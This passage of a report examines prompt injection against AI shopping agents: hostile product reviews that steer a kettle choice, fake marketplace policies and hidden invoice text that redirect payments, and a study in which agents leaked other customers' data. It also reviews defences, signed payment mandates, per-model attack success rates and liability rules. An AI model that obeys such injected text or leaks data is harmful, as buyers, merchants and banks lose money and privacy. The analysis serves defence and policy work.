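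*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents COBRA, a defence that attaches limits to each branch before the agent reads anything. A branch might allow an order on one marketplace to one address. COBRA checks the request that a click sends to the website, because the click alone doesn't reveal what it will do. In 74 test attacks, the attacker succeeded 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent, 87.8% against CaMeL-NOVA and never against COBRA. COBRA kept 97% of normal task performance. The researchers built these tests around branch steering, so the 87.8% doesn't show how well CaMeL-NOVA stops other attacks.

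COBRA can check the delivery address in an order only if it has an approved description of the site's operations. Without one, it can only restrict which sites the agent contacts, so it would miss a changed address on the same marketplace. Zingrillo and colleagues also say that its request checks don't verify whether a branch's condition is true or count how often the agent repeats a permitted request.

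If permission to act depends on a condition that only untrusted content can establish, COBRA asks the user about it before settling the plan. A user who wants the kettle only if it is quiet may not be able to answer, since they probably don't know how loud it is either.

Another 2026 successor, Baya, avoids clicks where it can. Its developers prepare a documented interface for each website in advance, and a model then writes and tests a program that uses it. If the program fails on the live site, the model can revise it up to three times. For these revisions, the model receives only error messages from the trusted interface, because an error message that quoted a review could expose it to injected text.

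*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* reports Baya's results on WebArena, the collection of test sites that includes StakeBench's shop. Baya completed 62% to 74% of the 171 shopping tasks, depending on the model, while ordinary agents with the same interface completed 50% to 71%. So a fixed plan doesn't have to make an agent less useful, although one of the three models did better without it. Some tasks are easier on the website, such as reordering an earlier purchase, which takes one button there but several separate requests through the interface.

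None of the attacks on Baya succeeded, but the researchers ran them on a code-hosting site and a forum, not in the shop. The comparison figures of 16.2% and 25.5% for ordinary agents count runs in which the agent took a step towards the attacker's goal, but full success never exceeded 5.6% for any combination of model and site.

Baya averaged 327 seconds and $0.70 per task, compared with 87 seconds and $0.34 for the ordinary agent with the same interface. It also needs a prepared interface for every site it uses, so it couldn't open a stranger's buying guide the way the kettle agent did. The approach therefore suits a retailer's own assistant, or an agent that uses a standard such as UCP, better than an agent that browses freely.

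### The kettle order under a fixed plan

The five-step program above affects the attacks from earlier experiments very differently. The table shows how, assuming the software enforces both the steps and the source of the address.

| What the hostile text attempts | With the fixed plan | On the approval screen |
|---|---|---|
| Add a toaster | Fails, because the plan adds one kettle | Visible |
| Change the delivery address | Fails, because the address must come from the account | Visible |
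| Post the user's address in a review | Fails, because the plan posts nothing | Not shown |
| Order the kettle three times | Fails, because the plan orders once | Visible as repeated requests |
| Call a loud kettle quiet | Can succeed | Looks correct |

A false rating would work the same way as the false claim about noise if the program ranked kettles by rating. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* calls this outcome manipulation and leaves it out of scope. Its example is a seller who tricks an agent into buying a counterfeit.

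The plan does limit how bad the result can be. Whatever the reviews contain, the user gets one item from $K$, which costs less than $60 and should arrive by Friday. At worst, they get the loudest kettle in that set. If the request is vague, the attacker has many more products to choose from, because almost anything could count as "a nice gift for my sister".

The noise estimate is the weak point, and the program could strengthen it by using Jacob and colleagues' median, taken over the noise scores from all of a kettle's reviews. A single hostile review would then usually have little effect on a popular listing. The attacker would need to post more fake reviews than there are honest ones, which would cost more and be easier for the marketplace to notice.

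### Action checks and spending limits in products

Released agents mostly use looser versions of these ideas. In December 2025, Google described a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that compares each action proposed by Chrome's agent with the user's goal and can veto the action. The critic receives information about the action but not the raw web page, so malicious text in a product review can't reach it directly. Chrome also limits which sites the agent may read during a task and which it may act on, and it asks the user before a purchase.

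This design is more flexible than a fixed plan because the agent can still react to what it finds. It could read a buying guide on an unfamiliar site without having permission to type the user's address there. The protection is also less certain, since the critic is itself a model and can make mistakes. It should catch an attempt to buy a toaster or change the delivery address, because neither fits the request, but it would probably miss a switch to a louder kettle.

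Spending limits are cruder but don't depend on a model's judgement. A $60 limit caps the loss on each order, but the agent could still place three $58 orders, for a total of $174, unless the limit applies to the sum. Even then, injected text could get the agent to buy a $58 kettle instead of a $45 one.

Limits matter most if users stop approving individual orders, as OpenAI expects them to do eventually. The software would then have to enforce everything the user cares about through rules set at the start. Price, quantity, address and delivery date are easy to turn into rules, but a preference for a quiet product is not.

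### Whether users notice a wrong order

User confirmation is the last safeguard in most of these designs, and it has the weakest evidence behind it. The tests of typed reviews, CaMeL-NOVA and Baya measured what the software did and didn't ask shoppers to approve tampered orders, so they can't show how many people would notice a changed address, let alone a worse product.

The indirect evidence isn't encouraging. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite research on app privacy notifications to warn that people who find a request annoying may not read it. They also cite evidence that lay people often rely too much on an algorithm's output, and warn about mental fatigue. Meta likewise lists a user blindly confirming a warning among the ways a design that follows the Rule of Two can still fail.

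These findings may not fully apply to shopping. People have more reason to read a request to spend $58 than a privacy notice, and they make such purchases less often than they dismiss notices. But an unfamiliar delivery address is easier to miss than a wrong product, especially on a phone, where the screen may cut off part of the address.

Confirmation is also less reliable if the agent writes the order summary that the user approves, because injected text can falsify that summary. In the public competition, one assistant's reply misstated the rating it had just posted. The wallet or the shop should therefore fill in the product, price, quantity and address from the order itself.

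Even an accurate screen would show only the kettle that the agent chose. To give the user a chance of catching the steered purchase, it would also have to show the $45 kettle and why the agent rejected it, such as a single review that called it noisy. The user could then open that review and judge it. But this takes time, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect people to ignore extra information once checking it becomes tedious. These details might be worth showing only when one review decided the outcome.

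## Tests of signed payment protocols

When a user approves an agent's order, the shop and the bank may have no proof of what the user agreed to. Signed payment protocols provide that proof through mandates, which record the order the user signed and make it hard for anyone to alter it afterwards. But a hostile review manipulates the agent earlier, while it is still comparing products, so the mandate accurately records a manipulated choice.

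### From a request to a signed order

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, relies on digital signatures. A signer uses a secret key to compute a signature for a particular document, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check fails if even one character of the document has changed. A valid signature therefore proves which key produced it and exactly what the document contained, but not that the signer had good reasons for signing.

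The first version of AP2 had three mandates:

| Mandate | Who signs or confirms it | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The user | The agent's understanding of the request, acceptable payment methods and an expiry time |
| Cart | The shop, then the user | The exact items, price and delivery address |
| Payment | The user | That an agent took part, and whether the user was present |

In the kettle example, the agent repeats the request to the user, who confirms it. The agent then shops as usual and picks a kettle. The shop draws up and signs a cart, which commits it to supplying that kettle at that price. The user sees the cart on a "trusted surface", such as a wallet's approval screen, and signs it with a key stored on their device. The card network and the user's bank can receive the payment mandate along with the charge.

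Google revised this scheme in April 2026. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has a checkout mandate for what the agent buys and a payment mandate for how it pays. Either can be open, with conditions such as a maximum price, or closed, with a single finished order. If the user is present, they sign the closed mandates. Otherwise, they sign open mandates beforehand, and the agent later signs the closed ones with its own key.

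In both cases the user gives approval on a trusted surface, which must run on software with no language model. This removes one weakness of approval screens, because the user no longer depends on a summary the agent wrote.

Let $C$ be the order that the shop signed, and $H$ a hash function, which computes a short fingerprint of a document. The closed payment mandate contains $H(C)$, so a thief can't use it to pay for a different order. If the user signed open mandates with conditions $\phi_1, \ldots, \phi_m$, the software that checks the order accepts it only if all the signatures are valid and

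$$\phi_1(C) \wedge \phi_2(C) \wedge \cdots \wedge \phi_m(C)$$

is true. For the kettle, the conditions might be one electric kettle, under $60, delivered to the saved address by Friday. An order with an extra toaster or a stranger's address would fail. The $45 kettle and the $58 kettle would both pass.

Developers can add new types of condition, but each needs a rule that software can evaluate, and it is hard to write such a rule for "quiet". A shop that is unsure what the user wants can also require them to come back and confirm, but it has little reason to be unsure when the agent has just picked its kettle.

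AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker. The protocol is designed to limit what a manipulated agent can get a shop or bank to accept.

### Other schemes and a common standard

Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a framework it developed with Google to work alongside AP2. According to the FIDO Alliance, members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group writing the payment specifications, and members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair another group on how agents authenticate themselves. The standard is still in progress. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* listed v0.2 as the current version as of August.

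OpenAI and Stripe announced a different scheme, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, 13 days after AP2. Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive* describes it as a direct connection between a language model and a shop's checkout, with payment through Stripe. AP2 instead adds mandates to protocols that agents already use, and it isn't tied to one payment company.

An agent that buys through UCP, the standard shop interface, might not use mandates. In the UCP version of August 25, 2026, mandates are an optional extension that applies only if both the shop and the agent's platform support it (UCP's *AP2 Mandates*).

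### A poisoned listing with valid signatures

Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, attacked a shopping system they built to AP2's original design. It had four agents, one each for shopping, the merchant, the user's credentials and payment processing, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers ran 10 trials without an attack and 10 with each of two attacks, and every trial used a request for outdoor basketball shoes.

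In the indirect attack, a dishonest seller put an instruction in a product description. The shopping agent ranked that seller's product first in all 10 trials. In six, the ranking clearly contradicted what the user had asked for, such as a preferred brand. In the other four, the product partly fitted the request, so it is harder to tell how much the injection affected the ranking. Without an attack, the agent never put an irrelevant product first.

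In the direct attack, a malicious user typed instructions meant to obtain other customers' data. The attack exposed another customer's data in two of 10 trials, and in three more the system partially attempted to access such data. The signatures stayed valid throughout because neither attack had to break or forge one.

Even with only ten trials, a result of 10 out of 10 puts the true success rate above about 74% at the 95% confidence level. Two out of 10 is compatible with a rate from about 3% to 56%, so the second result shows little more than that the leak can happen.

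Both results come from one shopping request, one model and instructions that the researchers wrote by hand. A different model might have resisted every time. Debi and colleagues also counted the indirect attack as successful whenever the product ranked first, but a real user would still have had to approve the cart and might have rejected shoes of the wrong brand.

The data leak probably depends more on how the researchers built their system. A language model helped decide whose data to retrieve, whereas AP2's current specification requires ordinary software to carry out every check. But Louck found a related flaw in Google's own sample code, where the Python version of the credentials service checked the mandate but not who presented it.

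The study's main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact success rates. The shop and the user sign whatever order the agent assembles, so the signatures on an order altered by an injection would be just as valid if only one injection in a thousand worked.

### Flaws in three commerce platforms

In July 2026 Louck reported 33 "structural" vulnerabilities in three platforms for agent purchases. A vulnerability is structural if an attack on it can succeed with certainty whichever language model the agent runs on. AP2 had 14, Fetch.AI's uAgents framework had eight, and Coralos, a server that coordinates agents, had 11. One of those 11 is a chain of three others, which together led to a hijacked payment.

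Many of these are familiar software bugs. In 13 cases, the platform failed to enforce limits on what a caller was allowed to do. Nine others are race conditions, in which two requests arrive so close together that both pass a check before the software records either one. In one test of such a flaw, two server processes accepted the same payment twice in 30% of trials when the gap between checking and recording was 0.1 milliseconds, and in 57% when it was 2 milliseconds. With a single process, this never happened.

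Louck studied the sample code that Google publishes for AP2 v0.2 and found 14 flaws. Three exist only in the Python version, and eight exist in both the Python and Go versions. The other three come from the specification. For example, it does not enforce restrictions on who may receive a payment, which matters most when the user isn't present to see the payee's name.

The reported success rate of 100% covers only the flaws, most of which were in Coralos, that Louck attacked on running systems. Louck tested just one of the AP2 flaws this way and established the rest by analysing the code. Companies that build products on AP2 may have fixed some of these flaws. Many of the attacks also require more access than a reviewer has, such as control of a marketplace's server or the ability to read its logs.

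Google's reward programme for reports about open-source software declined the AP2 findings because of their tier. That decision was about rewards and doesn't settle whether the flaws are real.

Louck turned the attacks into a benchmark, AIP-BENCH, which scores them with fixed rules. One rule checks whether the attacker's wallet address appears in the payment request. Unlike StakeBench, AIP-BENCH doesn't rely on a language model as judge, but fixed rules can't be used to determine whether an agent picked the wrong kettle for a bad reason.

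One attack, the fake marketplace policy with instructions for agents to pay the attacker, does depend on the model. Louck tested three wordings of it on eight models, with 180 trials per model, and counted a trial as successful when the agent selected the attacker's address.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% |
| Mistral Large | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 68% |
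| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in *Whispers of Wealth*, followed the instruction every time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate in the public competition, where hundreds of people revised their attacks until some worked. This result therefore shows only that it resisted three fixed wordings, not that it resists payment redirection in general.

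Louck attributes the differences to alignment training, since the small Claude 3 Haiku resisted and GPT-4o often didn't. The results suggest that size alone doesn't determine resistance, but they can't show which part of a model's training made the difference, because the models differ in many other ways.

### A defence between the agent and the shop

Louck's proposed defence, PCAT, is a program that sits between the agent and the shop's services and inspects their web requests. It checks that responses from a marketplace carry a valid signature, that a payment address belongs to the party claiming it, and that a caller may use sensitive functions such as completing a checkout. It also blocks certain forged requests and handles payments one at a time, so that two requests can't spend the same money.

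PCAT reduced the success rate of the tested attacks from 100% to zero in four of the five structural classes. For the fifth, in which login secrets appear in web addresses or logs, it could only issue a warning. It blocked none of 10,000 harmless requests, and its slowest check took about 0.2 milliseconds.

These figures cover only attacks that pass through PCAT. Fourteen of the 33 vulnerabilities lie outside it, including six of AP2's 14. Some of PCAT's checks also depend on other parties, since it can't verify a marketplace's signature until the marketplace starts signing. Louck tested PCAT against attacks from the same study and recommends an independent review before anyone deploys it.

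Signing marketplace responses would stop an outsider from replacing a listing with a poisoned one, but it wouldn't stop a dishonest seller from submitting one, because the marketplace would sign that seller's text too. TLS has the same limitation when a page contains a hostile review.

### Unit 42's fraud scenarios

Palo Alto Networks Unit 42's *The Invisible Death of Customer Loyalty* describes two ways criminals might exploit agents that shop over UCP. The researchers used language models to help create these scenarios and don't report that anyone has carried them out.

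In the first, an agent looks for discounts on a coupon site, where injected text gets it to put a gift card for the attacker in the user's cart. The theft works only if a badly designed approval screen shows the total without the items. Even then, a $100 gift card would raise the kettle order to $158, and a signed limit of $60 would block the order.

In the second scenario, which targets the shop, injected text on a product page gets an agent to claim an instant refund without proof of return. This can work only if the shop's system lets a customer's agent skip the return check. If ordinary software at the shop requires a delivery scan before every refund, the injected text can't remove that requirement.

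Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 also warns that after a theft like the gift card example, the agent would be blamed, but the retailer would pay the refund and suffer the damage to its reputation. This seems plausible, though the scenarios are hypothetical.

### What a mandate proves in a dispute

In fairness to AP2, its mandates are meant to make tampering detectable and leave evidence that both sides can check, not to judge products. If someone changes the delivery address after the user has signed, the signature no longer matches. If a customer falsely denies ordering a kettle, the shop can produce the signed cart.

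The documentation for the first version of AP2 includes a table of common disputes and the evidence for each. In one, an agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user approves the cart anyway. The evidence is the user's signature on a cart with the blue shoes, which presumably helps the shop. In another, an agent buying in the user's absence exceeds the budget, and comparing the intent mandate with the cart shows the discrepancy.

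The poisoned kettle review leaves no such discrepancy. The user asked for a kettle under $60, the order is for a kettle at $58, and every signature is valid. A mandate doesn't have to record the review that determined the agent's choice or the $45 kettle it rejected. More reliable signatures may make it harder for the user to argue that the order wasn't what they wanted.

The designers want a user, merchant or card issuer to be held responsible in most cases, and the agent only if it got a crucial decision wrong. Trusting a fake review might count as such a decision, but someone would have to prove that the agent trusted it. The table is only a guide. Each payment network sets its own liability rules, and the current specification does not cover the details of dispute resolution.

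Mastercard acknowledges that a payment may be technically authorised even when it is unclear whether the agent did what the user intended.

### Who pays for a manipulated choice

On September 22, 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB warned that shopping agents could increase scams, fraud and data breaches. Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) quotes their finding that consumers "are not sure whether they will be protected" or whom to contact if something goes wrong. The banks also worry that agents will type card details directly into websites or steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection.

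Banks want a record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer gave the agent, and what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). If "before" includes the pages that the agent read, this record could contain the hostile review, which a mandate doesn't. But it could also reduce privacy by revealing much of the customer's conversation with the agent. AP2's designers try to show each party only the details it needs.

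A bank may currently see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Banks have an interest in better records, because without them they may have to refund customers whose claims they cannot check.

GLEIF (2026), the foundation that oversees a global system of company identifiers, argues that existing law can already allocate liability, but that proof of delegated authority is missing. This argument is persuasive when an agent exceeds its authority, such as by spending $140 when its limit is $60. It helps less when an agent is steered into buying a kettle, as in the earlier example, because the agent stayed within its authority but used it badly.

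Current UK rules show how hard such cases can be. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* imagines a small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that gets the agent to pay into a different account. Two sets of rules might get the money back:

- Banks must refund payments that the customer didn't authorise. But a customer can consent in advance, and this business gave its agent permission to pay invoices, so the bank can argue that it authorised the payment.
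- Since October 2024, victims can also get refunds for bank transfers that a fraudster deceived them into making. The rules define this as manipulating, deceiving or persuading "a consumer", and it's unclear whether they apply when the fraudster deceived only the software.

The business has a reasonable case under the first rule, because permission to pay a supplier's invoice needn't include permission to pay whoever hid text in it. The user who bought the $58 kettle has a weaker case, because they wanted a kettle, approved this one and received it from a real seller. The second rule wouldn't help them if they paid by card, since it covers only transfers.

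US law is similar for credit cards. The Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but its definition of unauthorised use excludes purchases that the cardholder authorised or benefited from.

The US bank Wells Fargo told customers in November that they are responsible for what their AI agents do with their money (PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026)). Citi, PNC and Citizens gave customers similar notice about outside agents, according to Digital Royalty's *US Banks Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Regulators are reportedly examining whether such policies are unfair (PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026)), so the notices may not settle who pays.

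One practical argument against leaving the whole loss with the user is that the marketplace and the developer would then have less reason to prevent it. The marketplace can remove the fake review and the developer can make the agent harder to fool, while the user probably never sees the review. A bank can do little to prevent a manipulated choice, so making it refund every disappointing purchase would also be hard to justify.

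The user paid $13 more than necessary for a noisier kettle. Few people would start a dispute over that, even if they could prove that a fake review was responsible. They would do better to return the kettle, if the seller accepts returns.
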